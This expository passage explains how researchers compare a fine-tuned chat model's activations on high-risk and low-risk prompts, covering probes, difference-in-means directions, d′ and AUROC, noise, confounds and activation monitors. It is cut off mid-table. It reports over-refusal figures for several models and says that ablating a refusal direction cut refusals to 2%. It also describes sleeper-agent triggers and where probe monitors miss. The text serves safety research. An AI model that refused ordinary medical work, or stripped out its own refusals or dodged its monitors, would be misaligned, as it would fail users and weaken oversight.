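# Comparing a fine-tuned language model's activations on high-risk and low-risk prompts

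## What is compared, and what the comparison can show

A large language model computes a long series of intermediate vectors, called activations, as it turns a prompt into a reply. Researchers can record these activations in an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. In a common AI safety experiment, they run prompts labelled high-risk and prompts labelled low-risk through the same model and look for a consistent difference in the activations. They use such differences to build monitors that need little compute, to study how a model comes to refuse a request, and to check whether further training has damaged its safety behaviour.

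Recording the activations is easier than interpreting the differences between them, because "high-risk" has several meanings and a vector can contain information that has no effect on the reply.

### From prompt to activation

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta used repeatedly in the experiments below, has 32 layers, and each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers.

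Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings information to a token from the tokens before it. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update as

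$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h_0$ holds the vectors that the model looked up at the start. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer, so a prompt of 50 tokens yields 1,600 of them in the Llama model.

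Each layer only adds to the activation, so the activation at layer 20 equals the starting vector plus whatever the twenty layers have added. A difference between two classes of prompts at layer 20 may therefore come from any of those layers, or even from the starting vectors, which reflect only which words the prompt contains.

Chat models receive the user's words inside a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a template for Llama 2 in which one marker opens the user's turn, the user's text follows, and another marker closes the turn before the reply starts. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template can both reflect the whole request, and a researcher could read either. The closing marker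 is the same for every prompt, so any difference between prompts at that position must have come from earlier tokens through attention. Many templates also hold a system prompt, a standing instruction to the assistant, and changing it can alter the activations at every later token.

### What fine-tuning does to the model

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict text, then train it on conversations so that it answers requests and refuses some of them. Fine-tuning here means further training of such a model on narrower data, such as medical text. The checkpoint (saved set of weights) where fine-tuning begins is the starting model. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model instead of the starting model mixes the effects of fine-tuning with those of the earlier chat and safety training.

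Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, goes back to *LoRA* (2021). It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction beside it. In the form that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) uses,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than either side of $W_0$. The factor $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. At rank 8, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trained numbers instead of about 16.8 million. According to *BaLoRA* (2026), $B$ usually starts at zero, so before the first training step the model computes exactly what the starting model does. After training, the developer can merge the correction into $W_0$.

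This suits the comparison well because the two models have the same layers and vectors of the same length, and a researcher who keeps the correction separate can switch it off to get the starting model back. Training only a few weights can still cause large and widespread changes in the activations, because the corrections usually sit in many layers and each later layer works on input that the earlier ones have already shifted.

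Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as teaching mathematics or changing tone, can also change what a model refuses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a finding that training on grade-school mathematics compromised the safety behaviour of Llama-2-7b-chat. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 633 of 14,000 prompts drawn from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A version fine-tuned to be warmer refused 50, and one fine-tuned to be colder refused 710. The counts come from matching phrases such as "I cannot", so they probably include some replies that were not safety refusals, but the gap between 50 and 710 is too wide for that to explain.

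### Three meanings of "high-risk"

A prompt can earn the label for reasons that have little to do with one another.

A good answer to the question "Which drug would kill my uncle and leave no trace in an autopsy?" would help someone do harm. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,100 queries of this kind in ten categories, including covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. About 40% of them are framed as professional or forensic questions, which makes them hard to detect by keyword.

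A parent might ask, "My daughter is three and weighs 14 kilos. How much paracetamol can she have?" The parent means no harm and the model should answer, but it might answer wrongly. With the poisoning question, an accurate answer would do the damage. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "high-stakes" for contexts in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, and gives medical advice as an example. In practice, high-stakes prompts overlap with harmful requests, and the paper's test data include prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies.

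The third meaning is simply that the model refuses. "For my pharmacology exam: what is the lethal dose of morphine?" has a textbook answer, and a wrong one costs the student a mark. *CLINIC* (2025), a benchmark for healthcare models, counts definitions like this among the medically safe questions that sound risky, and uses them to test for excessive refusal. (The same question from someone planning an overdose would belong with the poisoning query, so whoever labels the prompts needs a rule about intent.)

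Refusal depends on the model as well as the prompt. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused 17.4% of 1,273 MedQA questions and 99.4% of the cases in a rare-disease benchmark. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the MedQA questions and none of the rare-disease cases. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused ten of 610 mental-health conversations, and Fable 5 refused three different ones.

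Some of these refusals may not come from the network itself. Many of Fable 5's refusals were empty text with a refusal code, which Okonkwo and colleagues interpret as a block on the model's output. Such a refusal need not correspond to anything in the activations. Running an open-weight model locally, with no outside filter, avoids this problem.

The meanings of "high-risk" differ most when people tell a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide. They are not asking for help to do harm, but a bad reply could be very harmful, and some models refuse. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on such disclosures from social media. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini declined to engage with 20.9% to 28.4% of them, depending on the dataset, while most of the other models hardly ever did.

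Goel and colleagues also computed a direction in activation space from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any about suicide. Disclosures that Phi-4-mini refused tended to score higher along this direction than those it answered. The AUROC, the chance that a random refused disclosure scores higher than a random answered one, was 0.73 to 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. Labelling the direction "harm" would therefore be a misreading, because it also tracked the refusal of people in distress.

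### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that one can predict a prompt's class from its activations. To support it, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, and scores it on prompts not used to train it. The separate test set is essential because a probe on the Llama model has 4,096 inputs, which is normally enough to fit 200 prompts perfectly even when their labels are randomly shuffled.

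A high score on new prompts still shows rather little. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They took the difference between the activations for "yes" and for "no" as answers to a question about doing something dangerous. These texts contained no trigger, yet the resulting direction identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. Their explanation was that the two kinds of prompt lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A detectable difference also doesn't have to come from safety training. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), two pretrained models already separated some harmful prompts from benign ones by topic, though not cleanly.

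A probe's score can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads, because an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test for use, the researcher has to change the activation during a run and observe the model's behaviour. Goel and colleagues removed the component along their direction. Phi-4-mini, which had refused 95% of harmful requests, then refused only 12%, and Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate dropped from 87% to 2%. When they removed a random direction instead, refusals were 94% and 89%. Without this control, one could suspect that any damage to the activations stops a model from refusing.

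Such a test is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. Barez and colleagues caution that if behaviour stays the same, the model may hold the same information elsewhere in another form. Even a success is evidence only about the behaviour measured. Goel and colleagues, for example, have good evidence that their direction contributes to refusal, but that is not yet evidence that the model uses the direction to assess risk.

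To show that fine-tuning changed the difference between activations on high-risk and low-risk prompts, a researcher needs measurements from the models before and after fine-tuning, and a reason to think the measurements comparable. Directions in the activations drift during training. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe fitted on one checkpoint degrades on another, and the drift can produce false positives when researchers compare two models. Almost any fine-tuning also changes the activations, whether the subject is cookery or medicine, so the researcher needs a second fine-tuned model, trained on data unrelated to risk, to estimate how much change to expect. These comparisons support a claim about what information can be read from the activations. To show that fine-tuning changed how the model *uses* information about risk, the researcher must also repeat the interventions in both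 models.

Observing a change in behaviour can't replace comparing activations, because a model can stop refusing dangerous requests while its activations still differ between dangerous and harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models and report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely altered its internal signal of harmfulness.

### The running example

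Suppose a researcher uses LoRA to fine-tune a safety-trained chat model the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical text, and wants to know whether the medical training has changed how the model handles risk. The researcher then runs 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk prompts through both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of Li and colleagues' 1,100 dangerous queries, as judged by GPT-5. UltraMedical, a medical model from the same Llama family, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and another medical fine-tune to 4.8%. Such a gap measures the effect of medical fine-tuning only if the medical model started from the Instruct checkpoint, because a model fine-tuned from the pretrained network never had Instruct's safety training to lose. It is also unclear whether medical fine-tuning makes models more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of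 Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with general ones on a different task and found no significant safety benefit overall, though UltraMedical was the one medical model that consistently improved.

Before recording anything, the researcher has to decide which meaning of "high-risk" the 100 prompts should share, where they come from, and what the low-risk prompts should resemble. Then come the system prompt, the token, the layer, and the way of turning two clouds of vectors into one measure of difference. The replies need labels too, since refusal is a separate matter from risk. Published studies differ on nearly all of this. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows a widely used recipe for finding a refusal direction, while McKenzie and colleagues wanted a monitor and Goel and colleagues wanted to explain refusals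 of distressed users:

| Choice | *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | McKenzie and colleagues | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk prompts | 450 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection | Synthetic messages that GPT-4o rated high-stakes | Generic harmful requests, none about suicide or self-harm |
| Low-risk prompts | 450 harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection | Synthetic messages that GPT-4o rated low-stakes | Generic harmless instructions |
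| Token | Last token | All tokens, combined with learned weights | Last token of the prompt |
| Layer | Three, at about 36%, 63% and 75% of the depth | Layer 31 of 80 | Middle layer for predicting refusals |
| Measure | Difference between the class averages | Trained probe | Difference between the class averages |

The researcher also chooses the number of prompts, and using 100 per class limits what the behavioural side of the example can show. At the rates Li and colleagues measured, the researcher should expect about two unsafe answers from a model like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five from the milder medical fine-tune and 61 from UltraMedical. That is enough to distinguish UltraMedical from the other two models, but the difference between two and five is too small to tell those two apart.

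## Measuring the difference between two sets of activations

After running both sets of prompts through the model, the researcher in the running example has two tables of activations. If the researcher reads one token at one layer, each table has 100 rows, one per prompt, and 4,096 columns. Comparing the tables column by column would give 4,096 small differences but no overall answer, so most studies turn each row into a single score and compare the two classes' scores.

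### Scoring each prompt

The usual starting point is the difference in means. The researcher averages the high-risk activations, averages the low-risk ones, and subtracts:

$$\Delta = \mu_H - \mu_L$$

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, separately for each layer and each template token after the request. They point out that the direction of this vector shows the direction along which the averages differ, and its length measures how far apart they are.

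The length of the difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the activations vary. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the average variance per dimension within a class was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. A difference of length 5 would be large in the Llama model and negligible in the Gemma model.

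To score a prompt, the researcher divides $\Delta$ by its length, which gives a unit vector $\hat w$, and projects the activation $x$ onto it. The projection $s = \hat w \cdot x$ multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. Each prompt now has one number, and d′ is the gap between the class averages in units of the spread within classes:

$$d' = \frac{\bar s_H - \bar s_L}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_L^2)}}$$

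*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) applies this formula to activations projected onto the line between two class averages, and takes the absolute value of the gap. If the projected activations average 7 for high-risk prompts and 3 for low-risk prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 in each class, then d′ is 2.

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. With 100 prompts in each class, it is the share of the 10,000 possible pairs in which the high-risk prompt scores higher, with ties counting as half. When both classes have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, the two measures are interchangeable. In units of that standard deviation, the score of a random high-risk prompt minus that of a random low-risk prompt has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the chance that it is positive is

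$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98.

AUROC compresses large differences in separation near the top of its scale. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. When they converted the same AUROCs to d′ by inverting the formula, the transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of that probe's d′.

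### Choosing the direction with a probe

The difference in means depends only on the two averages. A logistic probe also takes account of how the prompts scatter around them. It turns an activation into a probability that the prompt is high-risk,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and training adjusts the 4,096 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the correct labels of the training prompts as probable as possible. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, first rescales every dimension to mean 0 and variance 1, then penalises the squared weights. Without a penalty, training on perfectly separable prompts never settles, since larger weights always improve the fit. The direction of $w$ does settle, as Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain,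 on the plane that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

How far this direction lies from the difference in means depends on the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of every dimension within a class and the covariance of every pair. For two normal classes that share $\Sigma$, *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) gives the weights that a logistic probe approaches with unlimited data:

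$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

If the dimensions are uncorrelated and equally variable, this points the same way as $\Delta$. Two small examples show what happens otherwise.

Suppose activations had two uncorrelated dimensions. The class averages differ by 2 in the first dimension, where the standard deviation is 4, and by 1 in the second, where it is 0.5. The difference in means points mostly along the noisy first dimension and gives a d′ of only 0.62 (AUROC 0.67). The probe divides each difference by that dimension's variance, so it relies almost entirely on the second dimension and gives a d′ of 2.06 (AUROC 0.93).

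Now suppose that both dimensions have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the classes differ by 1 in the first dimension and not at all in the second. The difference in means ignores the second dimension and gives a d′ of 1. The probe gives the second dimension a negative weight, nearly as large as the positive weight on the first, and reaches a d′ of 2.29. The two dimensions contain much the same noise, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of it. Anyone who read the weights as a description of high-risk prompts would wrongly conclude that such prompts have low values in the second dimension.

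(Some authors would call 2.29 *the* d′ of this example. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) defines d′ over the whole space, which amounts to dividing the gap between the averages by the spread of a thin slice along the line between them. The spread of the projected scores is wider whenever other dimensions contribute noise.)

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms for the distinction from brain-imaging work by Haufe and colleagues. The probe is a filter, the direction from which the class is easiest to read, and the difference in means is a pattern, the direction in which the activations move when the class changes.

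In practice the researcher can't compute $\Sigma^{-1}$ from 200 prompts, because $\Sigma$ has more than eight million distinct entries and the estimate has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore added a constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariances have almost no effect and the result is the difference in means. A smaller $\lambda$ moves the direction towards the probe. A range of values was tested on three chat models and two contrasts: true against false answers, and positive against negative reviews. On new texts, directions with $\lambda$ close to the average variance had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means.

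The gap may be much smaller for harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions to 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in twelve models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.982 for a direction trained to maximise a smooth version of AUROC. The two directions were only about 9° apart, but training started from the difference in means, which probably kept them closer.

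A probe can detect a concept better than a difference in means but give a less reproducible direction. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured how well directions agreed across separate topics. In English, the agreement for one model was 0.79 with differences in means and 0.33 with probe weights. Agreement was higher with the difference in means in all eleven combinations of model and language listed, though the confidence interval included zero in four of them, and the layers had been chosen to suit the difference in means. The researcher would probably prefer a probe for detection alone, but the difference in means seems the safer choice for testing whether two models, or two sets of prompts, share a direction.

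### Cosine similarity and centring

To compare directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A value near 1 between the two class averages does not necessarily mean that the model treats the classes alike.

If the average activations on high-risk and low-risk prompts are (100, 1) and (100, −1), their cosine similarity is 9,999/10,001, or 0.9998. But if the standard deviation in the second dimension is 0.5, the two classes are four standard deviations apart in that dimension, and the AUROC is 0.998. The high cosine comes entirely from the first dimension, which has the same large value for every prompt.

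The remedy is to centre the data by subtracting the average activation of all prompts before computing cosines, as Marks and Tegmark routinely do. Here centring turns the class averages into (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. This cosine is no more informative than the original, because the averages of two equally large classes are always opposite after centring. The researcher should measure the separation between classes with d′ or AUROC, which centring leaves unchanged, and keep the cosine for comparing directions, such as the differences in means from two halves of the data.

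The cosine between two directions also needs a baseline. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. By that standard, a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance, although the angle is still about 73°. Real activations vary mostly in fewer dimensions, so directions fitted to them can have much larger cosines by chance.

### How noise produces a difference

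Suppose that risk makes no difference whatever to the activations. All 200 prompts draw their activations from one distribution, with variance 1 in each of 4,096 independent dimensions. The two class averages will still differ slightly in every dimension, by an amount whose variance is 1/100 + 1/100. The squared length of the difference in means adds up 4,096 such amounts, so the length is about

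$$\sqrt{4096 \times \tfrac{2}{100}} \approx 9$$

If the researcher then projects the same 200 prompts onto this direction, the class averages lie about 9 apart, while the standard deviation within each class remains about 1. This gives a d′ of 9 and an AUROC that rounds to 1. New prompts were not used to choose the direction, so their d′ is about 0, give or take 0.14 with another 100 per class. The d′ on the same prompts falls only slowly as the researcher collects more of them. With 1,000 per class, it would still be 2.9, and the AUROC 0.98.

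Noise also obscures differences that do exist. If the true class averages were 2 apart, the best direction would have a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. The difference in means estimated from 100 prompts per class would be the true difference plus a random vector of length 9, pointing mostly in other directions. On new prompts, this estimated direction would have a d′ of about 0.4 and an AUROC of about 0.62.

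These figures are a worst case, since the dimensions of real activations are neither equally variable nor independent. For a general covariance matrix, the d′ that noise produces on the fitting prompts is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2k}{n}}, \qquad k = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts per class, tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and $k$ acts as an effective number of dimensions. If $k$ were 50, the d′ with 100 prompts per class would be 1, which is less absurd than 9 and for that reason easier to believe. Well-separated classes need fewer prompts. Llorente-Saguer's differences in means stopped improving at about 50 prompts per class, but those prompts contrasted blunt harmful instructions with everyday requests.

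A trained probe can do even better on noise. Give each of the 200 prompts a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and look for weights that reproduce the labels exactly:

$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 200$$

That is 200 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. They have a solution for every labelling as long as the points are in general position, which here means that no point lies in the flat surface through the others. The plane $w \cdot x + b = 0$ then separates the +1 prompts from the −1 prompts. All prompts in a class get the same score, so the spread within each class is zero and d′ on these prompts is infinite.

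### Guarding against noise

The basic remedy is to compute d′ and AUROC on held-out prompts. Every step fitted to the data, including centring and rescaling, must exclude those prompts, and all paraphrases of a prompt should go on the same side of the split.

If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the one with the best test score, chance alone can raise the result. On 100 new prompts per class, a useless direction has an AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of cases, and the best of 32 independent useless directions would average 0.58. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar. Llorente-Saguer avoided the problem by using 100 prompts per class to fit directions, another 50 per class to choose the layer, and a separate test set. Three of the five sources in that test set were not used to fit directions or choose the layer.

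With only 100 prompts per class, setting half of them aside leaves just 50 per class for fitting the direction. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher divides the prompts into, for example, five groups, fits the direction on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been scored. The five directions differ slightly, so it is safer to compute an AUROC within each group and average the results than to pool all the scores.

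Shuffling the labels tests the whole procedure. The researcher assigns "high-risk" and "low-risk" at random, repeats every step, including the choice of layer, and records the final AUROC. Doing this a thousand times shows the range of AUROCs to expect when the labels are unrelated to the activations. If the shuffled runs average well above 0.5, information is leaking from the test prompts into the fitting. If they centre on 0.5 and few match or exceed the real AUROC, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real result.

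The result also needs a confidence interval, and the usual method is the bootstrap. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times and computes the AUROC each time. The middle 95% of these AUROCs form the interval. For an AUROC of 0.90 on 50 prompts per class, it would run from roughly 0.84 to 0.96.

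Resampling whole prompts is important because activations from the same prompt resemble each other. A hundred prompts of 50 tokens each contain 5,000 activations, but treating these as independent would make the interval far too narrow. For the same reason, Sadeghi and Becker resampled each question together with all its answers in a dataset with several answers per question. This interval still treats the fitted direction as fixed. To include the uncertainty from the choice of fitting prompts, the researcher has to resample those prompts too and refit the direction each time. The resampling has to come after the split, because otherwise copies of the same prompt could land on both sides and leak information between them.

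These checks cannot distinguish risk from any other consistent difference between the two sets. For example, a probe that has learned only differences in vocabulary will pass all of them.

### Combining scores across tokens

So far each prompt has contributed one activation. But monitors often have to judge whole conversations, where the sign of danger may be a single word near the beginning. In their 2025 study of high-stakes interactions, McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways to handle this.

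GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 messages for training. It first invented pairs of situations with the same topic and type of user. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is poisoning the local sea, while another class loses interest in composting. It then wrote a message for each situation in a specified tone, length, style and language. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those with middling ratings or low confidence.

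The test data came from six existing datasets, including medical notes, social media posts about mental health and synthetic dialogues with software tools. GPT-4o labelled these too. When the researchers rated samples by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on high or low stakes in 87% of cases and with one another in 78%, so the labels are reasonable, but the line between high and low stakes is blurry.

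All six probes use the same layer of Llama-3.3-70B, where an activation has 8,192 numbers. Five of them each learn one vector $\theta$ and score each token as $s_t = \theta \cdot a_t$, but they combine the scores differently. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to a message of four tokens with scores 0, 0, 6 and −2.

| Probe | How it combines the tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
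| Mean | Average of all scores | 1 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | −2 |
| Max | Highest score | 6 |
| Max of rolling means | Highest average over a window of neighbouring tokens (40 in the study, 2 here) | 3 |
| Softmax | Weighted average, with weights proportional to $e^{s_t/5}$ | 3.1 |
| Attention | Weighted average, with weights from a second learned vector | Depends on that vector |

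The softmax probe is a compromise between mean and max. Replacing the 5 in its weights with a much larger number would make all weights equal, and a number close to zero would put all the weight on the highest score. The attention probe learns separately what counts as high-stakes and where to look for it:

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta_v \cdot a_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\theta_q \cdot a_t}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_q \cdot a_j}}$$

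In one of the study's examples, the word "jammer" scored high under $\theta_v$, but $\theta_q$ gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best and performed similarly, while the last-token probe did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which would favour probes that use every token. Another drawback of taking the maximum token score is that longer texts have more chances to contain a high score. If token scores were independent noise with standard deviation 1, the expected maximum would be about 1.9 for 23 tokens and 3.2 for 804 tokens. These are the average lengths in the collections with the shortest and longest texts.

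Combining tokens before scoring can also give a different result from combining them afterward, although the order makes no difference for an average. Llorente-Saguer took the maximum of each dimension across tokens and then projected the combined vector, which differs from projecting each token and taking the highest score. The combined vector may not resemble any actual token's activation.

The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over the six test collections. Versions trained on smaller models did about as well, with 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B. But the AUROC had been above 0.99 on new synthetic messages from the same generator as the training data. Holding out prompts protects against noise, but results on a held-out set from the same source can still greatly overstate performance on other text. As few as 32 labelled examples from the target collection improved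 the probes noticeably. The study's error bars come from training each probe with three different random seeds, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to judge the conversations worked somewhat better than the probe. But the probe needs about a million times less computation than language-model monitors if the monitored model is running anyway. The researchers propose using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model.

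### AUROC and false alarms

Using a score as a monitor requires a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of high-risk prompts that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of low-risk prompts that do. AUROC equals the true-positive rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but most of that range is irrelevant to a monitor because it would produce too many false alarms. Fine-tuning the model may shift the scores and make an old threshold useless.

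False-positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector could miss every high-risk prompt at those rates, catch all of them from 1% upwards, and still have an AUROC of 0.99. For normal scores with equal spread, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is $\Phi(d' - 2.33)$:

| d′ | AUROC | High-risk prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
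| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

Even this relation fails when the two classes have unequal spread. With d′ at 2 and AUROC at 0.92, the detector catches 66% of high-risk prompts at 1% false positives if the high-risk scores have twice the standard deviation of the low-risk scores. It catches 7% if the low-risk scores have twice the standard deviation of the high-risk scores, because their long upper tail forces the threshold higher.

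At 1% false positives, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and their best language-model monitor caught 55%. In Llorente-Saguer's study, ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter safety classifier, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts, compared with the roughly 44% predicted by the normal formula. The shortfall was largest when the benign prompts superficially resembled harmful requests. In the same study, the difference in means caught 71% and the optimised direction caught 80%, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.007.

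Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, then among 100,000 conversations a monitor like McKenzie and colleagues' probe would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and about 1,000 others. The test collections contain equal numbers of high- and low-stakes examples and no ambiguous ones, so results on them don't show this ratio of false to correct flags. The probe could still be worthwhile as a filter for a second monitor, since a false alarm would then only require some extra computation.

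Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many low-risk prompts. One of McKenzie and colleagues' collections had 86 test examples, 43 of them low-stakes, and 1% of 43 is less than one example. In the running example, 1% of the 100 low-risk prompts is one prompt, so a single unusual prompt could move the threshold a lot. Even if none of the 100 crossed the threshold, the true false-positive rate could still be 3%. With 2,000 low-risk prompts, the 1% threshold would be based on the 20 highest scores.

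## Wording, format and source as rival explanations

A difference in activations may pass every check against noise and still be unrelated to risk, because prompt sets taken from different collections differ in many ways besides risk.

AdvBench and Alpaca, the pair used in the refusal-direction recipe described earlier, differ in wording as well as risk. AdvBench contains harmful requests such as "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally", while Alpaca contains everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A classifier with no concept of risk could separate the two by detecting mentions of crimes and weapons and the word "illegally". Other collections also differ in form. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives samples from several. Dolly, a harmless collection, has short factual questions, while one jailbreak opens with a story about two bots and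 another attack is hidden in the output of a shopping tool.

Many studies combine harmful prompts from one source with harmless prompts from another. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, with ten harmful prompts for each, and used Alpaca prompts as the safe baseline for all 55.

### How wording enters the difference in means

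A simple model shows what happens to the difference in means. Suppose that each property of a prompt shifts the activation by a fixed vector:

$$x = c + R\,r + \sum_j F_j f_j + \text{noise}$$

$R$ is 1 for a high-risk prompt and 0 for a low-risk one, and $r$ is the shift that risk causes. Each $F_j$ is some other property, such as the prompt's length or whether it is a command, and $f_j$ is the shift that goes with it. Apart from noise, the difference in means is then

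$$\Delta = r + \sum_j \left(\bar F_j^{H} - \bar F_j^{L}\right) f_j$$

where the bars are averages over the high-risk and low-risk prompts. If 90% of the high-risk prompts and 40% of the low-risk ones are commands, half of the "command" vector ends up in $\Delta$. Collecting more prompts from the same two sources reduces the noise but leaves this sum as it was.

If one collection ends its prompts with a full stop and the other doesn't, a researcher who reads activations at the last token of the request is comparing different tokens, whose embeddings alone separate the classes. Reading activations at a later template token avoids this mismatch, although attention can still carry information about the full stop to that position.

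In the running example, comparing 100 dangerous medical queries with 100 Alpaca instructions would mostly show how the model's activations differ between medical and everyday text. Fine-tuning on medical text would probably change that difference a lot, and the researcher could easily mistake this for a change in how the model handles risk.

### Accuracy within and across datasets

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct tests of this problem. The final version appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. The tests used Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so the results describe open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The paper counts a prompt as malicious if it comes from one of seven collections of harmful requests, and as benign if it comes from a collection of ordinary instructions or questions.

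The probes were support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, and they read the last token at the last layer. Trained on one malicious and one benign collection, they classified held-out prompts from the same two collections with over 98% accuracy. The researchers then trained on Alpaca plus one malicious collection and tested on three collections that the probe had not seen. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were typical:

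| Malicious training set | Same collections | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
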